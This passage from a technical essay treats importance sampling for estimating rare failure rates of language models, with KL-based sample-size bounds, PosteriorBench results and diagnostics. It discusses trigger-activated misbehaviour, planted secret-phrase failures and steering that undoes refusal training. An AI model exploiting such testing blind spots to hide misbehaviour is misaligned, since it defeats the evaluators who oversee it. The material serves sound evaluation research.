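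In this example, biased sampling gives a relative error of about 130% over many runs, compared with 95% for 10,000 naive draws, because half the sampling budget goes to a region with one eleventh of the failures.

### Where pockets come from

The simplest case is a model trained to misbehave only when a particular phrase appears, so that prompts without the phrase give no warning. Hilton's hypothetical model works the same way, except that its trigger is evidence that the year is 2032.

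Ordinary safety training can also leave sharp boundaries. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) describes models that accept one phrasing of a request and refuse a close paraphrase. The study clustered 10,000 prompts by intent and compared each refused prompt with its nearest accepted neighbours. A model's overall rate of false refusals can hide these contradictions.

The boundary can also lie inside the response. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) examined a version of Llama that learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. On the prompts studied, the first sentence of its reasoning largely determined whether it refused. When the researchers fixed that sentence and sampled the rest, openings with very similar meanings consistently led to different outcomes. A proposal that favours one of these openings could easily miss the failures that follow another.

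A model can also fail through several separate mechanisms. *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (2026) gives a mathematical example. Draw a sequence of letters, each equally likely to be any of four, and call it a failure if one letter makes up at least half the sequence. A proposal that favours one letter produces many failures, but its estimate settles at a quarter of the true rate, with a small reported error. The longer the sequence, the less likely this proposal is to sample failures dominated by any of the other three letters.

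### Abruptness and coverage

The reweighting identity holds for any rule that sorts cases into failures and non-failures, even if the boundary between them is not smooth. The estimate was fine even though the failure rate dropped abruptly from 1% to zero at the edge of region A. Suppose the tester learns about the phrase, takes a tenth of the draws from the pocket, and splits the rest equally between A and everything else. This change to the proposal brings the relative error over many runs to about 3%, even though the model's behaviour is as abrupt as before.

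Smooth behaviour doesn't guarantee a good estimate either. The model that computes $|x|$ has no jumps, but a proposal centred on one side of zero misses half of the model's failures.

Abrupt changes in model behaviour cause problems before any weights are computed, when the tester builds the proposal. Every search method uses some cases to predict others. A gradient predicts the effect of a small change to the prompt, a steering vector applies a difference between two sets of responses to new cases, and a learned score rates cases by how closely they resemble earlier failures. These methods work if the cases around a failure look slightly worse than average. If a pocket of failures is surrounded by ordinary cases, the search has no signal to follow, and the proposal reaches the pocket only by luck.

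*Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) includes an engineering test problem in which the function that defines failure changes abruptly near the third of three failure regions. Samples from a light-tailed proposal never reached that region during adaptation, so the final estimate was too low. Samples from a heavy-tailed proposal, which puts more probability far from the cases already found, were more likely to reach it.

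### How many draws a proposal needs

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, worked out roughly how many draws it takes to get an accurate estimate. Let $r$ be the proposal's hit rate and $D$ the forward KL divergence from the failure posterior to the proposal's hits. The number is

$$n \approx \frac{e^{D}}{r}.$$

Getting one hit takes about $1/r$ draws, and representing the failures properly takes about $e^D$ hits, so the total is about $e^D/r$ draws. Naive sampling has $D = 0$ and $r = \mu$, so it takes about $1/\mu$ draws.

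Their theorem says how quickly the estimate improves above this number and deteriorates below it. For a failure $y$ drawn at random from the failure posterior, let $L$ be the average of $\ln(w(y)/\mu)$, which equals $D - \ln r$. With $n = e^{L+t}$ draws, where $t \ge 0$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left|\frac{\hat\mu}{\mu} - 1\right| \le e^{-t/4} + 2\sqrt{\Pr\left[\ln\frac{w(y)}{\mu} > L + \frac t2\right]}.$$

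With only $n = e^{L-t}$ draws, for any $\delta$ between 0 and 1,

$$\Pr\bigl[\hat\mu \ge (1-\delta)\mu\bigr] \le e^{-t/2} + \frac{1}{1-\delta}\Pr\left[\ln\frac{w(y)}{\mu} \le L - \frac t2\right].$$

The second inequality means that a tester with far too few draws will probably get an estimate that is too low. Chatterjee and Diaconis didn't try to make the bounds tight. Bringing the term $e^{-t/4}$ down to 0.1 takes 10,000 times the basic number of draws, which is far more than most problems need.

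Over $n$ draws, the weights of the sampled failures should add up to $n\mu$ on average. Suppose that most of the failure rate comes from failures that each have weights above $10n\mu$. A sample of $n$ draws from the proposal then contains fewer than 0.1 of these failures on average. Most samples therefore contain none, and the estimate tends to be too low because it includes only the other failures.

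*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) studies a sequence of problems in which the failure may become ever rarer. It shows that $\hat\mu/\mu$ converges to 1 if and only if $w(y)/(n\mu)$ converges to zero for a random failure $y$, which means that a typical failure must contribute only a negligible part of the total weight.

The pocket example fails this test, because ten failures in eleven have a weight of 2 and the expected total weight for 10,000 draws is only 1.1. Chatterjee and Diaconis's formula gives a less clear result here. With a hit rate of 0.505% and a forward KL divergence of 3.9, it gives about 9,700 draws, so a tester with 10,000 might think that was enough. But the formula gives only the rough size of the threshold, and a reliable estimate takes many times more draws. This proposal needs about 1.65 million for a relative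 error of 10%.

Beh and colleagues also show that if $L$ is much smaller than $\ln(1/\mu)$, the reweighted estimate converges whenever the naive one does, so a biased search can safely replace naive sampling.

### Mismatch adds up over a response

KL divergence adds up over the tokens of a response, so the number of draws needed can grow exponentially with length. Chatterjee and Diaconis give an example in which a tester flips a fair coin and reweights the results to represent a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. If each flip stands in for a token, each token adds 0.082 to the KL divergence, which implies a sample of about 3,700 for 100 flips and about $2 \times 10^{14}$ for 400. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) also describes how variance grows roughly exponentially with the number of dimensions,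 and notes that a well-designed proposal can reduce this growth.

This problem is familiar in reinforcement learning for language models, where researchers often reuse responses written by a slightly older version of the model. The exact correction weights each whole response by the product of its tokens' probability ratios between the two versions, but *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) calls the resulting gradient usually intractable because sequence likelihoods vary over a large range. A popular alternative weights each token by only its own ratio. Zhang, Ye and Jin point out in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) that this introduces a bias because it ignores how the two versions differ in the text before that token. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) leaves this bias uncorrected but bounds it, and the bound grows with the drift summed over the whole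 trajectory.

If the tester ignored the ratios for the early tokens, the estimate would be calculated as though the original model reached the start of a dangerous ending as often as the unsafe proposal does. Some bias of this kind is acceptable in a training run, but usually not in a failure-rate estimate.

One shortcut that Zhang and colleagues use does carry over to testing. They multiply the ratios only up to the token in question, which is exact for anything that depends only on the text so far. A tester can likewise stop multiplying once the judge's verdict is settled partway through a response, for example after an agent has deleted a database. The ratios for the remaining tokens average exactly 1, so leaving them out adds no bias and reduces the noise.

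The probabilities can also be slightly wrong. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how text-generation software and training software assign different probabilities to the same token. If a tester takes $p$ from one program and $q$ from the other, and the ratio $p/q$ is consistently 0.1% too high for each token, the weight of a 1,000-token response will be 2.7 times too large. Testers can easily guard against this by computing both probabilities with the same program.

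### PosteriorBench

PosteriorBench shows how large these problems are for real language models. Xun and colleagues already had a billion responses from a small Qwen model, so they could measure forward KL directly, using held-out real examples of each behaviour. They built 21 tasks, each pairing a prompt with one of seven behaviours. The probability of the behaviour ranges from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-1}$ across tasks. The behaviours are easy to check automatically, such as using profanity, mentioning goblins or writing a sentence of the form "it's not X, it's Y".

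Each method had to produce a proposal that shows the behaviour in at least 10% of its responses. Xun and colleagues counted the inferences needed to build each proposal, with each response generated or scored counting as one inference. The methods that needed fewer inferences gave the model a system prompt or a steering vector. Those that needed more trained the model, and the simplest of these used naive sampling to collect responses that showed the behaviour, then fine-tuned the model on them.

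No method was faithful while using little compute. The methods that used the least compute hardly improved beyond 100,000 inferences, while fine-tuning on real hits caught up with them after about a million and kept improving. None of the training methods from earlier research, including one based on the learned twists of Zhao and colleagues, did clearly better than this simple baseline. At small budgets, most of them failed to reach the required hit rate because they had to find their own hits and found too few to learn from.

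One task illustrates what the KL figures mean for estimating a failure rate. The prompt asks what "get sandbagged" means, and the model uses a particular profanity in about one in 18,000 responses. The last column shows the result of applying Chatterjee and Diaconis's formula to the measured values.

| Proposal | Hit rate | Forward KL | Draws needed (rough) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive sampling | 0.0056% | 0 | 18,000 |
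| Fine-tuned on real hits | 18% | 3.1 | 120 |
| GFlowNet (trained on its own samples) | 88% | 9.1 | 10,000 |
| Mixture of up to 16 system prompts | 26% | 14.2 | 6 million |
| One fixed instruction to swear | 17% | 16.3 | 70 million |
| Best single system prompt | 28% | 25.1 | 300 billion |
| Steering | 20% | 50.0 | over $10^{22}$ |

Four of the six proposals need more draws than naive sampling, even though all six hit thousands of times more often. The steered model reached its 20% hit rate by writing gibberish that contained the profanity, and the original model would almost never produce such text. The steered model's forward KL equals the cap that Xun and colleagues placed on each response, so the true value may be higher.

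Estimating the rate with the fine-tuned proposal takes very few draws, but building the proposal took 3.7 million inferences. The same number of naive draws would have found about 200 failures and measured the rate to within about 7%. Fine-tuning on real hits is therefore a poor way to estimate a single failure rate, though it could be worthwhile for someone who wants a steady supply of realistic examples.

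Xun and colleagues also used the proposals to estimate the rates, with 960 draws each. They report errors in nats (natural-log units), where 1 nat is a factor of 2.7. Average errors for the two best prompt methods levelled off at 3 to 4.5 nats, or factors of 20 to 90. Fine-tuning at its largest budget had an average error of 1.4 nats, a factor of four.

The theory predicted well which estimates would be accurate. Of 4,968 proposals that met the hit-rate requirement, 1,394 needed fewer than 960 draws according to the formula. Their median error was −0.07 nats, or about 7% too low. Most of the rest gave underestimates, and the more draws a proposal needed, the further its estimate fell short. In practice, a tester can't sort proposals this way, because the formula uses the forward KL, and calculating that requires a collection of real failures.

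Prompting and steering also had high KL divergences on larger models, with 27 and 31 billion parameters. Every method did worse than on the main tasks when tested on two behaviours that need a language model as judge, in responses of up to 2,048 tokens. One behaviour was directly encouraging the user to commit suicide, with a probability of $2.2 \times 10^{-4}$, and the other was claiming to have a body, at $8.6 \times 10^{-4}$. Neither is especially rare for the benchmark. Xun and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to the longer responses.

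### Why steering looked better on harmful requests

These results seem to contradict *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, where steered proposals matched naive sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer draws. Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of behaviour. Across the 108 pairs of prompt and behaviour with enough hits to measure, steering always reached the required hit rate for profanity, em dashes, Chinese characters and repeated words, but never for goblins, mentions of ChatGPT or "it's not X, it's Y". Both groups included common and rare cases, so rarity doesn't explain the split. The pattern partly held for the larger models, where steering did better than a plain instruction on Chinese characters and worse on "it's not X, it's Y".

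Harmful requests are unusually well suited to steering because safety training has taught the model to refuse them, and weakening one internal direction undoes much of that training. The harmful answer the steered model gives is often one the original model could have given if its response had begun differently. There is no obvious reason why a single direction would similarly control whether a model mentions goblins.

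The tests also differed in ways that favoured the harmful-request study. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* left out requests with no failures in 10,000 naive samples and raised every estimate below $10^{-6}$ to that value before comparing, so an estimate of $10^{-12}$ for a true rate of $10^{-3}$ would have counted as a thousandfold error instead of a billionfold one. It also chose the steering strength together with the settings that blend the original model back in, whereas Xun and colleagues added blending as a separate step. Blending lowered both KL divergences for every method they tried it on, but they did not apply it to steering runs that missed the hit-rate requirement.

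PosteriorBench's requirement is stricter than an estimator needs. A proposal with a hit rate of 2% and a forward KL of 2 fails the benchmark, but an estimator using it would need only about 370 draws. On the other hand, Xun and colleagues chose the steering vector separately for each task, which should have helped the steered proposal. Together, the studies support using steered proposals for refusals that fail at rates of about $10^{-3}$ and above. For other behaviours, a tester should first check a steered proposal against known rates.

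### Diagnostics

Most checks on an importance-sampling estimate use the same sample as the estimate, so they miss whatever the sample missed. One common check is to keep drawing until the estimated variance is small. Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that, for any tolerance, this check will probably pass by a sample size that depends only on the tolerance, however hard the problem is. That sample size is about $2 \times 10^{303}$ for a tolerance of 0.1, so the proof matters mainly in principle. But their coin example shows the same fault in practice. With 100 flips, the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small up to a million draws and was misleading about the actual error.

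"The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling" suggests computing the largest weight as a share of the total, averaged over repeated samples, and treating the sample as too small if that share is above about 1%. The paper also describes a case where this check fails. The proposal picks evenly among a very large number of cases, while the reference distribution puts about half its probability on just one of them. Until that case is sampled, all the weights are equal and the check passes, although the sample is missing half the probability.

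Repeating the whole run helps if one run will probably miss the pocket but several runs will probably hit it at least once. In the region-A example, ten runs might give about $10^{-5}$ six times, $2.1 \times 10^{-4}$ three times and $4.1 \times 10^{-4}$ once. The mean is the true rate, $1.1 \times 10^{-4}$, but the median is 11 times too low. A tester who discards the high results as outliers loses the only evidence of the pocket. The largest-weight check also works here, since the largest share averages about a third over many runs.

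Ten runs help mainly because they contain ten times as many draws. If the proposal sampled the pocket only once in a billion draws, the ten estimates would all be wrong even though they agreed closely.

### Several proposals and planted failures

Using several proposals is the natural remedy when a model has several ways to fail. In the four-letter example, an even mixture of four proposals, one for each letter, kept the estimate within 2% of the true rate at every sequence length tested. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) spreads its draws over several proposals that adapt during sampling. On a problem with three failure regions, most of its draws ended up covering all three, and its estimates were essentially unbiased in most tests. Two competing methods gave biased estimates, and the bias tended to grow as failures got rarer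 or samples got smaller.

In the four-letter example, the mathematician knows how many kinds of failure there are. On PosteriorBench, a mixture of up to 16 system prompts had lower forward KL than the best single prompt and about the same reverse KL, so it covered more of the real failures. Its estimates were still off by a factor of 20 or more on average. One language model wrote all the candidate prompts, which may have limited their variety. A mixture of a steered model, a fine-tuned model and prompts from several writers would probably work better.

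A tester can estimate how much a search misses by planting failures of known frequency. One team fine-tunes a copy of the model to fail on 20 secret phrases, and a second team, which doesn't know the phrases, runs the full search. If the search finds all 20, the tester can be 95% confident that it would find at least 86% of similar failures. That figure may not hold for failures that arise by accident, which may be harder to find than planted ones. Rehearsing the search on PosteriorBench takes less work, because Xun and colleagues have released all the responses, and anyone can define a new behaviour and look up its true rate.

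### Naive draws and bounds

Naive draws are the only part of the budget that doesn't depend on the tester's guesses about where failures lie. They rarely find very rare failures, but they let the tester put an upper limit on how common undiscovered failures could be. In the 61% of runs that miss the pocket, the tester has 5,000 naive draws from outside A with no failures among them. With 95% confidence, failures outside A contribute at most $3/5{,}000$, or $6 \times 10^{-4}$, to the overall rate. That limit is 60 times the reported estimate of $10^{-5}$, and the true rate is well below it.

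Lowering the limit to $10^{-5}$ would take about 300,000 ordinary draws, the same as if the tester had never searched. The search lets the tester estimate precisely how much the known failures add to the failure rate, but what the tester can conclude about other failures depends on the number of ordinary draws.

A lower bound stays valid even if the search missed a pocket of failures. The 50 hits among 5,000 draws from A show that the overall rate is at least about $7 \times 10^{-6}$. Honest reporting would therefore give a range of $7 \times 10^{-6}$ to $6 \times 10^{-4}$ for the overall rate, and state separately that the failures found contribute about $10^{-5}$ to it.
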